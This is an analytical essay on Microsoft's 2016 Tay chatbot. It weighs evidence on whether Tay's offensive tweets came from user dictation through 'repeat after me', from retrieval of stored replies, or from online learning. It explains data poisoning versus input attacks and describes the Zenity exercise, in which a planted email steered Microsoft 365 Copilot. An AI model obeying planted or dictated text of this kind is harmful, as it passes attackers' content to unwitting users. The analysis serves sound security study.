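5. A ranking model gives each candidate a score. The score depends on how well the reply fits the user's message, the conversation so far and the persona, and on how closely the stored message resembles the new one.
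6. XiaoIce picks at random from the candidates whose scores exceed a set threshold.
7. If no candidate is valid, or if the user's message contains improper content, XiaoIce sends a line that staff have written, such as "let us talk about something else".

People taught the ranking model what a good reply is by grading examples from 0 to 2. In one example, a user complains of a stomach ache. "Exercise is good for your health" gets 0, a question about whether the user has been drinking hot water gets 1, and an invitation to chat as a distraction gets 2. A 0 means the reply will probably end the conversation, and a 2 means it will probably please the user and keep the conversation going. The grades do not measure whether a reply is true, so the model can score a false reply highly if it suits the question and the tone.

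### From stored replies to offensive tweets

This procedure could turn a harmless sentence into Holocaust denial. Suppose the store contains an exchange in which somebody asked "did the moon landing happen" and a friend joked, "it was made up". In another, somebody wrote "we visited the holocaust museum" and got the reply "so moving, we went last year". A user now asks whether the Holocaust happened. The search fetches the first reply because the two questions have the same form, and the second because both messages contain the rare word "holocaust". The ranking model then compares the replies with the new question. Only "it was made up" answers it, so that reply scores higher and the bot sends it.

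Cleaning the store would not have helped in this invented case, because nothing was wrong with the joke. Zhou and colleagues write that even a simple "Yes" from XiaoIce could offend in some contexts, and that deciding which replies are good will remain difficult for many years. To prevent the denial, the bot would have to recognise the subject of the question and switch to a prepared line, as XiaoIce does when a message contains improper content.

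The store might equally have contained real Holocaust denial, which is common enough online. If "it was made up" was instead a general-purpose reply, Tay should also have sent it to people who asked whether other events had happened. Anyone with a large collection of Tay's tweets could check whether it did.

Tay's two replies about Jenner are even easier to explain. When a user types only a name, the ranking model has almost no information for choosing a reply, so admiring and hostile replies fit about equally well. Suppose that 400 stored replies about Jenner pass the threshold, 300 of them admiring and 100 hostile. Each user then has a one in four chance of a hostile reply. Two users who send the same message, or one user who sends it twice, will get opposite opinions with probability 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 37.5 per cent. The bot could have posted both tweets without any change to the model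 between them, because it was quoting two different people.

Contradictions of this kind are a known weakness of the method. Shum and colleagues list inconsistent personality and responses in long conversations as XiaoIce's main technical limitation. Generating replies would not have removed this weakness. Zhou and colleagues show a simple generation bot that gives its age as 16 and then, when the question is reworded, as 18. The contradictory tweets about Jenner and feminism are therefore good evidence that Tay had no settled opinions, but not evidence of which method it used.

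Retrieval could also explain the Gervais tweet, though perhaps less directly. XiaoIce has a second store of single sentences, which the team took from public lectures and quotations in the news. Nobody wrote these sentences as replies. To search this store, XiaoIce first adds related topics to the user's message, so a question about Beijing also brings up sentences about the Great Wall. A question about Gervais and atheism could bring up a remark that mentions both without answering the question. Tay's tweet fits this pattern because it never says whether Gervais is an atheist, but it could just as well be an insult from an ordinary Twitter argument.

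### Whether Tay worked the same way

We can only infer that Tay worked like XiaoIce, because Microsoft has never published Tay's design. Microsoft wanted to try a bot like XiaoIce in another culture, so it would have been natural to reuse the software. The dates also fit. Zhou and colleagues' table of XiaoIce's versions shows that the first was built on retrieval and that generation arrived only with the fifth, in August 2017. Tay appeared in March 2016, between the third and fourth versions.

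Retrieval was also the better method for a bot that had to entertain people. In a test that Zhou and colleagues describe, three judges graded replies on the same scale from 0 to 2. Retrieval alone averaged 0.87, and generation alone 0.40. The judges gave a 0, meaning that a reply was beside the point or unsympathetic, to 35.0 per cent of the retrieved replies and 66.6 per cent of the generated ones. A team that wanted good jokes in early 2016 had a strong reason to avoid generation, since it still did badly in this test, published more than two years after Tay. The retrieved replies that scored 0 recall the confusing and irrelevant tweets that Quartz noticed from Tay.

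There is some evidence against the inference. The same table of versions lists no American launch before the fourth version, in August 2016, five months after Tay, and Shum and colleagues call the American version Zo. Microsoft may have left Tay out because it was embarrassing, or Tay may have been a separate program. Microsoft's researchers were also working on generating replies by 2016. Zhou and colleagues describe a model from that year that learned to imitate characters from the sitcoms *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*. Microsoft's research group helped build Tay and may have tried such methods in it.

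*Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), a text on dialogue systems, calls Tay "generation-based" in a footnote. It uses Tay only as an example of a bot that produced offensive text, and it cites no source for the label. The claim is therefore only an assertion, though it carries some weight because the distinction between retrieval and generation is central to the book's subject.

Later writers who connect Tay with XiaoIce are not much better sourced. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) says that Microsoft re-engineered XiaoIce into Tay, right after quoting Lee's question about a different cultural environment, which doesn't mention engineering. The same passage says that Microsoft released a "patched" version on 30 March that behaved as badly as before. Microsoft said Tay's return that day was an accident, and Meyer saw no racism in the new tweets.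 *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2025) says that Tay's models were similar to XiaoIce's, but the source it cites dates from 2015, before Tay existed, and so can describe only XiaoIce.

Tay may also have combined the methods, as XiaoIce later did. It probably took most of its ordinary replies from a store, since that would explain both the copy Smerity found and the dated complaint about Jenner. This is far less certain than the finding that users dictated many of the worst tweets, which is based on threads that people could read at the time.

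Even if Tay used XiaoIce's software, it did not have everything in the 2018 system that Zhou and colleagues describe. The part that judges emotion and fit with the persona came into use only in July 2018. A bot from 2016 would have had a cruder way of keeping nasty replies out.

### How many offensive replies to expect

Smerity noted that a bot that posts 96,000 tweets in a day is almost certain to post any insulting reply it has stored. Tay posted about that many in 16 hours. If one in 1,000 of its stored replies were offensive, and it used its replies about equally often, it would post about 96 offensive tweets without learning anything. If one in 200 were offensive, it would post about 480.

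| Assumed share of offensive replies | Offensive tweets in 16 hours | One on average every |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | About 10 | 100 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 96 | 10 minutes |
| 1 in 200 | 480 | 2 minutes |
| 1 in 32 | 3,000 | 19 seconds |

All of these rates are assumptions, since nobody outside Microsoft has seen the store. The last row is for comparison, as 3,000 is a crude estimate of how many launch-day tweets Microsoft deleted. The store would need a remarkably high share of offensive replies to account for all of them. Dictated tweets would account for much of the remainder. Users who kept asking about Hitler would account for more, because a retrieval bot answers such messages with replies people once gave to similar ones.

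The lower rates are plausible even for a company that cleaned its data carefully. Suppose that 2 per cent of replies on social media are offensive and that a filter catches 95 per cent of those. About one reply in 1,000 in the cleaned store is still offensive, which gives the 96 tweets. A filter that catches only 75 per cent leaves about one in 200. For at least an even chance that none of 96,000 tweets is offensive, the share would have to be below about one in 140,000, so the filter would have to catch more than 99.96 per cent of offensive replies. Microsoft may therefore have "cleaned and filtered" the data, as it claimed, and the data could still be the source of a few dozen terrible tweets.

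Newspapers reported about half a dozen offensive replies that users had apparently not dictated. Even the lowest rate in the table would produce that many, so their number is not evidence that Tay was learning from its users, though it doesn't rule that out.

Smerity proposed a simple remedy: remove everything that discussed Hitler from the training data. He saw no reason for a bot to tweet about Hitler when a PR department wouldn't let its human staff do so. If the Gervais tweet was already in Tay's data, this would have stopped Tay from posting it. It would not have prevented the replies about the Holocaust, Jenner or feminism as the newspapers quote them, because none of them contains Hitler's name. Smerity conceded that a bot with a swearing filter could still post something insulting, and the same is true of a bot with a Hitler filter.

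### The answers about Gamergate

Tay's replies about Gamergate were quite different from its replies about Jenner. In an early reply quoted in The Washington Post, Tay seemed to back the campaign, saying "i think i do". The Post doesn't give the question, but here too the offence comes from it, since those four words would be harmless after almost any other question.

The Washington Post reproduces one of the nearly identical answers that people later received about Gamergate: "Gamer Gate sux. All genders are equal and should be treated fairly." Few subjects divided Twitter more, so if Tay had been picking at random from what people there had written about Gamergate, the answers should have varied as much as those about Jenner. The obvious explanation is a hand-written rule that detected the subject and sent one of a few prepared lines. Developers often write two or three versions of such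 a line so that the bot seems less mechanical.

Wikipedia quotes Gizmodo's opinion that Tay "seems hard-wired to reject Gamer Gate". Gizmodo relied on the same replies as the Post, so its agreement adds little. XiaoIce's design is stronger support because it shows that Microsoft's chatbots did switch to staff-written lines when a message raised a bad subject. However, XiaoIce's lines change the subject instead of taking a side as Tay's did.

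The style of the sentence is a weaker clue. It has capital letters and full stops, like the "You are too fast, please take a rest" warning that Fortune (2016) quotes from the accidental return, while the replies about Gervais and Jenner are in lower case. Punctuation may not reliably identify prepared lines, though, because somebody on the staff presumably wrote Tay's farewell tweet, which has none.

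A rule triggered by a subject's name does not cover related subjects. Tay said all genders were equal when people asked about Gamergate, and on the same day it called feminism a cancer. A rule that looked for the word "Gamergate" would also have missed Zoë Quinn's name. Neither the Post nor Business Insider records the prompt that led Tay to insult her, so a user may have dictated the insult, or Tay may already have had it stored.

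## Whether Tay learned from its users that day

The usual account of Tay depends on an argument with three premises:

1. Microsoft designed Tay to learn from its conversations.
2. On launch day, users sent it a great many hateful messages.
3. Tay then posted hateful messages.

All three premises would also be true if users had dictated some of the tweets and Tay had taken the rest from text that Microsoft collected before the launch. To conclude, as most reporters did, that Tay had learned hatred from its users, we need a fourth premise that people rarely state: the hateful tweets resulted from messages that other users had sent Tay earlier that day. In the notation used earlier, those messages must have changed θ, the part of the bot that everyone shares.

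The first premise is ambiguous, and nobody disputes the second. The third is true of a small share of Tay's 96,000 tweets, and there is hardly any evidence for the fourth.

### What Microsoft promised

Kati London, who led Tay's development, said in BuzzFeed News' *Microsoft Introduces Tay, an AI-Powered Chatbot* that "The more you talk to her the smarter she gets". She explained that she meant Tay could speak to you "in a way that's more appropriate and more relevant". A profile of each user would be enough to keep this promise, because London was describing better replies for the same person who had been talking to Tay.

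After the shutdown, BuzzFeed News quoted only the first half of the remark and called it "undeniable now". Walker quoted all of it in *Reason*, but still took it to mean that Tay drew on racist remarks "when responding to other people". Wired's *It's Your Fault Microsoft's Teen AI Turned Into Such a Jerk* (2016) made a similar leap, concluding that Tay "learns more the more we interact with her" from the Microsoft website's promise of an experience "more personalized for you". Jezebel's *How Microsoft’s teen Twitter bot turned into a racist nightmare* went furthest, describing a bot that would take new information from its Twitter followers and use it in future conversations. That may have been Microsoft's plan, but London didn't say so in the remark.

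Tay also tweeted to users about how it learned. In Ftrain's *Meet Tay*, the author asks the bot what database it uses, and it replies, "Talking with humans is my only way to learn #WednesdayWisdom". The reply doesn't answer the question, and the hashtag suggests that somebody wrote the line for launch day, which was a Wednesday.

Honkware's collection of Tay's tweets supports that suspicion. Three stretches of about 100 tweets each, from 9:38, 9:39 and 9:47 pm Eastern on launch day, cover 64 seconds in total. In the first and third, Tay posts "I learn from chatting with humans #WednesdayWisdom" to two people and "The more I talk to humans the more I learn #WednesdayWisdom" to two others. Staff almost certainly wrote these lines. If Tay kept posting them at that rate, four in about 300 tweets, it would have posted about 1,300 over the whole day. Many people who thought that Tay was learning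 from them had probably seen one.

The collection has no stated origin, but these tweets look genuine. Twitter encoded the time of posting in each tweet's ID, and the IDs at the start of the three stretches match the listed times to the second. The times are also in the format that Twitter used when a program requested an account's tweets. Such a program could normally fetch only the latest 3,200 tweets, or about 12 minutes' worth at the pace of these stretches. Somebody therefore probably saved them that evening, before Microsoft's known deletions the next morning.

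### What Tay kept, and for how long

Some of Tay's learning is well documented, but it concerned individual users. At 9:39 pm Tay asked two people for their zip code and one for their gender, and at 9:47 it asked another for a zip code. In the same few seconds, it joked to a user that it had stored them as "HUMAN980056342-11", then gave the name they had told it, a smiley. These details belong to u, what the bot stores about one user.

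Microsoft also kept conversations. According to CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot*, Microsoft stated on Tay's web page that users could delete their profile, but that it might retain anonymised data and conversations for up to a year. Users had to request the deletion through a contact form, according to OnMSFT. Trend Hunter's *Microsoft's 'Tay' AI Uses Conversations to Collect User Data* (2016) says the purpose of the storage was "to improve understanding", and Engadget had given a similar reason on launch day.

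Microsoft very likely kept users' messages to improve later versions of Tay, since the web page implies this and a research team would want to do it. People often conflate this with the separate claim that those messages changed Tay's replies to other people within 16 hours.

The first claim gives little support to the second. Suppose Microsoft's staff had planned to add each day's conversations to Tay's stored replies overnight, after removing names and offensive text. That quick schedule would fit every promise about Tay getting smarter. But Tay posted its last tweet just after midnight at the end of its first day, so the first update would never have reached the public. Wired reports that Tay went offline "to absorb it all". Read literally, this would mean Tay absorbed the conversations after it stopped tweeting, but the phrase was surely a joke.

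Storing messages doesn't rule out immediate learning, because a program can save a message and also learn from it at once. But Microsoft would need to store anonymised messages for a year to improve the bot slowly, while a bot that learned on the spot could do without that storage.

Quartz reports that Microsoft blocked users who had provoked the offensive tweets. Blocking would stop those users from dictating more, but if Tay had learned from their messages, it would have gone on repeating them to everyone else. The blocking is only weak evidence that Tay was repeating users rather than learning from them, since a company in a hurry might block abusive users whatever the cause.

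### Mortensen's living corpus

Dennis Mortensen is the only outside expert known to have described a mechanism by which Tay could have learned within the day. He ran x.ai, a scheduling-assistant startup unrelated to Elon Musk's later company xAI. He told Wired that Tay probably drew on a living corpus, a collection of text that keeps growing while the bot runs. The system "injected new data on an ongoing basis", he said, including the "exact conversations" that people had with the bot.

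According to Wired, the idea that Tay took in new text as it arrived is an inference from Microsoft's earlier work on XiaoIce. Mortensen reasoned that Microsoft wanted Tay to talk about almost anything, including the weather and the news, and that a fixed collection of text would contain nothing about the day's events.

Microsoft's later account of XiaoIce partly supports Mortensen. Zhou and colleagues wrote in 2018 that XiaoIce's developers added the bot's own conversations to its stored replies after launch. The developers also cleaned the text they added, and Zhou and colleagues don't report that a conversation became available to other users within hours. Mortensen may have been right about the source of new text but wrong about how quickly it reached other users.

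His argument from current events is weaker, because a bot can mention today's events without learning from its users. At 9:38 and 9:47 pm, Tay repeatedly told people that it was National Puppy Day, which falls on 23 March every year, so staff could have prepared the line weeks earlier. Tay could also look things up. At 9:39 it sent two people short links of the kind Microsoft's search engine Bing produces, and according to its web page, it might use personal details to search on a user's behalf. With a user's zip code, it could have searched for the weather without remembering anybody's conversation.

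A few of Tay's tweets, which repeat what "people are saying", do resemble the output of a living corpus. According to one, people are saying that if you love your kids, you vote for Bernie Sanders. According to another, they are saying that the authorities are investigating Sanders over campaign money. A third, in reply to a user, reads "vote for a liar, a wealthy bigot, or ben carson" and adds that Tay had heard people say this a lot. In each, the software seems to have put a sentence from elsewhere into a prepared frame.

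If the sentences came from users that day, this would be online learning. But Ben Carson had given up his campaign for the Republican nomination in early March 2016, nearly three weeks before the launch. Whoever listed him among the choices was most likely writing while he was still a candidate, so Microsoft probably collected that sentence before the launch. The date of one sentence can't settle where the others came from, but it does show that Tay could seem to repeat what people were saying that day when it was repeating older text.

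Some of Tay's small talk seems even older. It replied to one user with "my homecoming photos", and American schools hold homecoming in the autumn.

### Four tweets in one picture

Many readers will have seen a picture that seemed to show Tay learning from its users. On 24 March the Twitter user Gerald Mellor posted four of Tay's tweets together and wrote that the bot had gone from "humans are super cool" to "full nazi" in under 24 hours. The Verge put his post near the top of its article but warned that the matter was "not quite as straightforward as that". Ftrain told the same story in a sentence, and The Root's *How Social Media Turned Microsoft’s Teen Chatbot, ‘Tay,’ Into a Nazi-Loving Racist* started from the same friendly tweet.

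The four tweets are stamped with dates and times but no time zone. Mellor's first tweet is stamped 20:32 on 23 March, and it must have come after Tay's launch at 12:14 UTC. The last is stamped 11:45 on 24 March, and it must have come before Tay stopped posting shortly after 04:00 UTC. The only whole-hour time zone that fits both is eight hours ahead of UTC, the time in Singapore and Perth, which was 12 hours ahead of New York.

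| Time in the picture | Eastern time, 23 March | What Tay posted |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March, 20:32 | 8:32 am | "humans are super cool" |
| 24 March, 08:59 | 8:59 pm | That it was a nice person, "i just hate everybody" |
| 24 March, 11:41 | 11:41 pm | That feminists should die |
| 24 March, 11:45 | 11:45 pm | That Hitler was right |

The picture shows the tweets in the order Tay posted them. But Tay posted the first one 18 minutes after the launch, and all three hostile ones after 7:55 pm, when instructions for using "repeat after me" appeared on /pol/. By then Tay would post any sentence a user gave it. The picture leaves out the users' messages, so a reader can't tell whether someone dictated the hostile tweets.

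In the three stretches from that evening, Tay's ordinary small talk is nearly all in lower case, and capital letters appear mainly in lines that look prepared, such as the ones about puppies. The tweets about feminists and Hitler begin with capitals. Staff would not have prepared them, so a user probably typed them. The tweet about hating everybody is in lower case and may well be Tay's own, but it reads like a teenager's joke.

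Four tweets out of 96,000 can illustrate almost any story about how Tay changed. A different selection could show it becoming friendlier. At 9:39 pm, 40 minutes after tweeting that it hated everybody, Tay told a user "i love you", and it sent the same words to someone else eight minutes later.

The three stretches are a better sample, since nobody chose the tweets for their shock value. By 9:38 pm Tay had been online for more than 13 hours, and some of the accounts it was answering had names showing support for Trump or the far right. The roughly 300 tweets contain no slurs, praise of Hitler or Holocaust denial. The closest are a garbled reply that calls a user "you african", another in which Tay claims to be the user's boss and calls them a slave, and the bare phrase "against-sjws", a jibe at left-wing activists. If 1 per cent of Tay's tweets at that time had been like those that made headlines,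 the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.

That calculation assumes that the tweets are independent of one another and that whoever saved them left none out. It also covers only one minute, and the times in Mellor's picture suggest that Tay's worst hours may have come later. But if Tay had learned hatred from its users throughout the day, its tweets at 9:38 in the evening should not have looked this harmless.

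Comparing Tay's launch-day replies with those from the week before would also help, and BuzzFeed's reporter provides a little evidence from that week. He asked Tay whether it would kill baby Hitler, a well-known thought experiment, and it said, "Of course." That answer could be compared with Tay's later praise of Hitler, but Tay gave some version of "of course" to three people in the 300 tweets, so it may have been an all-purpose yes. The reporter's teenage brother complained that the robot was hitting on him, so at least the flirting, which people also found embarrassing on launch day, began before the public launch.

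### The search for reused words

The statement that Tay "absorbed" its users' invective comes from BuzzFeed News, which wrote that the internet fed Tay poisonous ideas "until she began to regurgitate them on her own". The article's examples are of dictation and the photo game, and none shows Tay doing this on its own. Alex Kantrowitz, who wrote the article, repeated the explanation on public radio a few days later, saying in an interview published by WCLK (2016) that Tay had started to "take on that personality" as people put more terrible things into it. Because both reports come from Kantrowitz, they count as one source.

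Other accounts describe two stages. Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) says that Tay at first only repeated what trolls told it, but before long had "learned" to say such things without any goading. A later account in the AI Incident Database says that Tay "internalized" some of the trolls' language, and gives the tweet about Ricky Gervais as its example. That tweet shows that Tay could be offensive without being told what to say. But nobody has found a user who sent Tay the same idea earlier, which would be needed to show that Tay had internalized it.

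Russell Thomas made the most precise version of the claim that Tay learned from its users that day, and he also checked it. In his post on Exploring Possibility Space, he first wrote that dictated text went into Tay's language system, where its words became "reusable and remixable". He added that because Tay learned in real time, the trolls strengthened those words every time they used them in conversation.

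At 5:25 pm Pacific the same day, Thomas added a note saying he now thought the paragraph was wrong. "After some searching", he had found no evidence that Tay used the dictated text later. Tay seemed to repeat it only once, on command, and the trolls then spread it by retweeting it or posting pictures. Thomas deserves credit for leaving the original paragraph in place with the correction under it, since he had good reason to want the claim to be true: it made the flaw he was writing about more serious.

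Thomas's search was short, and he was writing after Peter Lee's apology of 25 March. Microsoft had begun deleting tweets on the morning of 24 March, and its first deletions would probably have included any reply to a stranger in which Tay reused a dictated slur. If 100 of Tay's 96,000 tweets had contained reused text, someone who read 1,000 tweets at random would have had a 65 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If Microsoft had already deleted 90 of the 100, the chance would have dropped to about 10 per cent.

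Thomas presumably searched for particular phrases, which is more efficient than reading at random. But a search for exact words would miss text that Tay had remixed, and he couldn't see private messages or anything on Kik and GroupMe. His withdrawal removes the best argument for reuse, but it doesn't show that reuse never happened.

Smerity thought it possible that Tay did no online learning, but had only one copied reply as evidence, and a bot can both reuse old text and learn from its users.

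Tay's contradictory opinions don't show whether it learned from its users, though they are sometimes taken as evidence that it didn't. The Verge thought that some of the bad material was "sinking in", but observed that the bot had no coherent ideology, since it insulted feminism and praised it within 15 hours. If hostile users had been retraining Tay all day, its opinions should have moved in their direction. The Verge gives no times for the four tweets on feminism, so nobody can tell whether its opinions moved that way. The wording of one, "i love feminism now", hints at a change in the other direction. Even a retrieval bot that learned by adding users' messages to its store would contradict itself, because it would still draw on the old replies.

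Honkware's collection contains one possible case of learning. At 9:47 pm, within 15 seconds, Tay posted "repeat after me" to two people and "this is a repeat after me song!" to a third. By then the instructions had been on /pol/ for almost two hours, and many users must have typed that phrase to Tay. A bot with online learning might well have learned it from them and started using it with others.

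There are two more ordinary explanations. A user who knew about the command could have told Tay to repeat the words "repeat after me", which is an obvious joke to try. Or Tay was answering people who had given it the command, and its software found stored replies to similar messages. The line about the song sounds like somebody introducing a sing-along. If the second explanation is right, the command had not worked for those users, perhaps because Microsoft's staff had already switched it off. That would also explain why none of the 300 tweets is "I will do my best", the polite reply Tay used to give when a user asked it to repeat something.

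The tweets name the three people Tay was answering, so one could look up what they wrote among the 122,000 tweets mentioning Tay that Stuart Shulman found for sale in April 2016, unless they wrote in private or have deleted their messages. If none of the three had used the phrase, learning would become a serious possibility.

### Two bots that did learn

Two chatbots from the same period picked up racism from their users, according to their developers. Those cases give an idea of what to look for in Tay's.

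The first is Anthony Garvan's 2014 guessing game, *Bot or Not?*. After the excitement over it had died down, Garvan tested it himself. According to a Washington Post article carried by NDTV, he typed "Hi!" and the bot answered with a racial slur. He then read the comments about the game and found that some players had worked out that the bot would eventually reuse what people said to it. A handful had "spammed the bot with tons of racist messages".

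This is far better evidence of learning than any screenshot of Tay. Garvan had said nothing offensive, so neither dictation nor context explains the slur. It came up in a new conversation with someone other than the spammers, long after they had finished. Garvan also knew how his program worked and could identify the people responsible. His repair fits this explanation, because he removed the slurs from what the bot had learned and changed the game to tease players who tried to put them back.

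The second is the bot whose developer traced its racism to a single user in the logs. In his comment on the forum Hacker News, which Exploring Possibility Space reprints, he adds that he left the bot alone to see whether it would recover. It insulted people for a while "until it learned some more words", and after a few months it was much less racist but still had occasional lapses. One would expect a slow recovery. Suppose such a bot has 5,000 harmless phrases and a troll adds 1,000 racist ones. If it picks phrases at random, one reply in six will be racist. After other users have added 54,000 harmless phrases, one reply in 60 will be.

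The two small bots apparently learned much of what they said from their users, so a few people could have a large effect. Tay, by contrast, had a large body of text from the start. If it stored a million replies, the same 1,000 racist additions would make up only about one in 1,000 of them. A day of trolling might then have changed Tay slightly without anyone noticing.

The effect would be larger on subjects that the trolls kept raising. If the store held 200 exchanges about the Holocaust and users added 800 hateful ones during the day, four out of five candidate replies to a question about the Holocaust would come from those users, while Tay's answers about puppies would stay the same. If a bot like Tay was learning, its answers to the same question should therefore drift between morning and night.

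Gamergate is the only subject on which anyone recorded Tay's answers changing that day, and they moved away from what the trolls wanted. In an early reply Tay had seemed to back the campaign, but at 9:38 pm it told a user, "I do not endorse Gamer Gate. All Genders are equal." Staff had evidently written that line, and a prepared answer would hide anything Tay had learned on the subject. Tay also gave one well-known reply about the Holocaust, but there is no earlier answer to compare it with.

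The Future of Life Institute's article warned that finding out where an AI system learned something may be hard, because the system may take in more data than a person could sift through. Garvan and the Hacker News developer were able to find out from ordinary records. Tay received far more messages, but a computer could compare them with its 96,000 tweets in minutes, looking for sentences that one user sent Tay in the afternoon and Tay sent to a stranger that night. Microsoft had the logs, but if it ever made that comparison, it has not published the result.

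## Whether Tay was a case of data poisoning

Data poisoning means corrupting a system by inserting harmful examples into the data it learns from. Security researchers have used Tay as an example of it since at least 2017, and textbooks and consultants now do too. The label is accurate only if Tay learned from its users on launch day, and there is hardly any evidence that it did. If it did not, the trolls embarrassed Microsoft but did not poison the bot that was tweeting.

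### What poisoning requires

In data poisoning, an attacker adds examples to a system's training data, and after retraining, the system behaves differently towards people who had nothing to do with the attack. Spam filters were an early target. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, describes how Nelson and colleagues got a filter to discard legitimate email by letting it learn from spam that contained ordinary words.

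Suppose 100 messages in a filter's training data contain the word "invoice", and 10 of them are spam. The filter treats the word as a sign of a genuine message. An attacker then sends 400 junk emails that mention invoices, and people mark them as spam. The filter retrains overnight on data in which 410 of the 500 messages with "invoice", or 82 per cent, are spam. The next morning an accountant sends a customer a real invoice, and it goes to the junk folder.

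Biggio and Roli write the attack as two nested problems. In slightly simplified notation, with θ again standing for everything the system uses for all its users:

θ* = the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P, θ)

P* = the P that maximises L(V, θ*)

D is the clean training data, P is the attacker's examples, and L is the loss, a number that grows with the system's mistakes. The upper line is ordinary training, except that the developers train on P as well. In the lower line, the attacker chooses P so that the trained system does as badly as possible on V, a set of untampered examples. Biggio and Roli also describe a version in which the attacker chooses which wrong answers the system should give on V. Anyone who had poisoned Tay would have wanted this version, with hateful replies to ordinary messages as the wrong answers.

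V matters most in judging Tay. If a system goes wrong only while the attacker is typing to it, its loss on V hasn't changed, and the attacker hasn't poisoned the system.

An attacker can also leave the training alone and look for an input that makes the finished system misbehave, which Biggio and Roli call evasion. For example, a spammer may get a message past a filter by misspelling the words it looks for, but the filter treats everyone else's mail as it did before. In the notation used earlier, poisoning changes θ, while someone who attacks through the input leaves θ unchanged and picks the message m, or builds up the conversation c or the user's stored profile u.

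MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on computer systems, makes a similar distinction but calls both sides "poisoning". In MITRE D3FEND's *Poison Training Data*, the attacker modifies the data a model learns from, or its labels. In MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, the attacker instead adds instructions to a chatbot's memory or exploits its use of earlier messages in a thread. Those are u and c, and the model stays the same.

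Dictation is the extreme case on the input side, since the bot posts the user's own message m and the parameters θ don't change. If one user dictated a slur and a stranger asked about puppies a minute later, the stranger would get the same answer as if nobody had dictated anything. The answer could change only if the software also saved the dictated sentence and used it in replies to other people. Dictation would then have been the channel for poisoning, but the poisoning would have happened because the software saved the sentence.

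Retraining needs a broad reading here, because a retrieval bot can start using a new sentence as soon as somebody adds it to its store. MITRE ATLAS, the organisation's public collection of attacks on AI systems, includes an exercise of August 2024 that shows the effect. Researchers at the security company Zenity sent an email to an organisation that used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that files incoming mail in a database and searches it for answers. The email contained an attacker's bank details, worded to match a question about where to send a payment. When a user asked that question, Copilot could return the attacker's account. (The email also told Copilot to disregard other sources, so the exercise mixed stored text with an attack through the input.)

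### What a demonstration looks like

Biggio and Roli report a small experiment with the evidence needed to support a claim of data poisoning. They trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 0s, 4s and 9s apart using 200 clean images, and measured its errors on 2,000 validation and test images. They then measured the effect of adding poisoned images to the training set and, for comparison, images with random wrong labels. Because the training set was so small, just ten poisoned images would make up almost 5 per cent of it, so the attack was far easier than it would be against a large commercial system. But the researchers knew what they had added, could compare the classifier before and after, and could distinguish the effect of well-designed poison from that of ordinary bad data.

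Cases outside the laboratory are messier, though some come with decent evidence. The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, the forerunner of ATLAS, describes one, and Hack Liberty's *Case Studies Page* preserves a copy of the matrix. Christiaan Beek of the security company McAfee noticed an unusual burst of uploads to a site where antivirus companies share malware samples. Somebody had used a program to produce mutated copies of one piece of ransomware. The copies shared between 74 and 98 per cent of their code and had the same creation time. Several companies' products began to classify them as ransomware, even though most wouldn't run. Beek could point to the inserted files and to how the products later classified them, but nobody has published equivalent evidence for Tay.

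### How the label spread

Biggio and Roli used Tay to show that poisoning was more than an academic exercise. They wrote that Microsoft shut the bot down because it made racist comments "after being poisoned", citing a February 2017 *Wired* article on how to keep AI from turning racist. They did not quote any tweets or describe any retraining. Two sentences later, they mentioned an accusation that the antivirus company Kaspersky had poisoned its competitors' products and noted that Kaspersky denied it. They added no such caveat about Tay, perhaps because Microsoft had issued no denial.

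The most influential version came two years later, in IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), which the AI Incident Database reproduces. The article describes a plan for Tay to discover patterns of language in its interactions and emulate them in later conversations. It also states that Tay "internalized" some of the trolls' language, but its only example is the untraced tweet about Ricky Gervais. It names no source for either claim.

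The threat matrix followed in 2020. According to Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems*, thirteen organisations compiled it. The article opens with Tay, which it dates to May 2016, two months late. In the copy at Hack Liberty, the entry on Tay describes three steps: Tay used its interactions as training data, "average users of Twitter" coordinated to exploit this loop, and the poisoned data led Tay to generate more reprehensible material. The entry cites Peter Lee's apology for Microsoft and the *Spectrum* article. Hack Liberty also holds a version with the same three steps that cites only the apology. The apology never states that Tay trained on its conversations that day, so that version has no source for its central claim.

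MITRE created its present record, "Tay Poisoning", in October 2020 and last modified it in August 2025. It has four steps:

1. The attackers reached Tay through Twitter messages.
2. Tay used its interactions with Twitter users as training data, and the attackers coordinated to deface the bot by exploiting this feedback loop.
3. They repeatedly sent Tay racist and offensive language, using "repeat after me", and so skewed its dataset.
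4. Tay's algorithms began to learn to generate such material, and its "internalization" of the language made it repeat it, without prompting, to "innocent users".

The attackers did have access to Tay. Russell Thomas claimed that dictation skewed Tay's dataset, then withdrew the claim. The wording of the last step is so close to the *Spectrum* article that it very likely comes from there. No named user, quoted message or date supports any of the three steps that involve learning. Besides the apology and the *Spectrum* article, the record links to the AI Incident Database, which reproduces that article, and to a catalogue of AI vulnerabilities.

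The record names Microsoft as the "reporter" of the incident, and Microsoft is the one organisation that could have looked in Tay's logs. If its engineers had told MITRE that the dataset shifted, that would be the best evidence there is. But the record contains nothing from inside the company, and the only Microsoft document it links to is the apology. In Hack Liberty's copy of the older matrix, the entries on two of Microsoft's own security exercises include the words "Reported by: Microsoft", but the entry on Tay does not. "Reporter" may simply mean that Microsoft had made the incident public.

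The claim has also moved into academic papers. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* appeared online in 2025 but has a 2020 copyright line, so it shouldn't count as a new finding. It states that Tay added every new conversation to its database and trained on it each time, citing Neff and Nagy, who took their description of the design from an article about XiaoIce. It also states that Tay would parrot a dictated phrase and then incorporate it into its vocabulary. PCWorld published nearly the same sentence in 2016 but prefaced it with "many believe", which the paper omits.

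The same paper reproduces the tweets from Gerald Mellor's picture as examples of what Tay wrote "as it was learning". It describes Tay as going from "humans are super cool" to hating everybody in a matter of minutes, but the two tweets are 12 hours and 27 minutes apart in the paper's own table.

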